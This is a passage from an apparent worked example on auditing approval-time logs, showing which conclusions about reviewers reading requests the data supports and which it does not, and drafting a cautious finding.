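| New, under 60 words | 2,400 | 700 | 80 |
| New, 60 words or more | 1,400 | 300 | 420 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

The log supports these statements:

- Half of the approvals took 4 seconds or less, and most of those were repeats.
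- Reviewers approved 500 of the 3,800 new requests (13%) too quickly to have read them in full in the review tool.
- The problem is concentrated in long requests, where the share is 30%.

It does not support these:

- Reviewers approved 5,000 requests without reading them. The 4,000 fast repeats may rest on an earlier review, although the auditor should check that the first approval of each was not also too fast.
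- Reviewers evaluated the 5,000 slower approvals. Some of those times may include interruptions, and a median does not limit how long the slow cases took.
- Reviewers catch most bad requests, or miss most of them. The log contains no requests whose right answer is known.
- A particular reviewer was careless. Some of the 500 requests may have been read in a code editor, and among fast approvals of all kinds the share that nobody read depends on how common unread approvals are in that team.

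The median alone would not have shown most of this. If all 10,000 requests had been new and at least 60 words long, the same 4-second median would mean that at least half were approved too quickly to have been read.

The auditor's next step is to have a second person read the 500 requests in full, along with a random 300 of the other 9,500. If none of the 300 should have been rejected, the share of bad approvals among the 9,500 is probably below 1%, or about 95 requests. Until then, the auditor can sign this finding:

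> Between July and September 2026, reviewers approved 500 of 3,800 new requests faster than a person could read them. We have not established whether the reviewers had read those requests elsewhere, or whether any approval was wrong.
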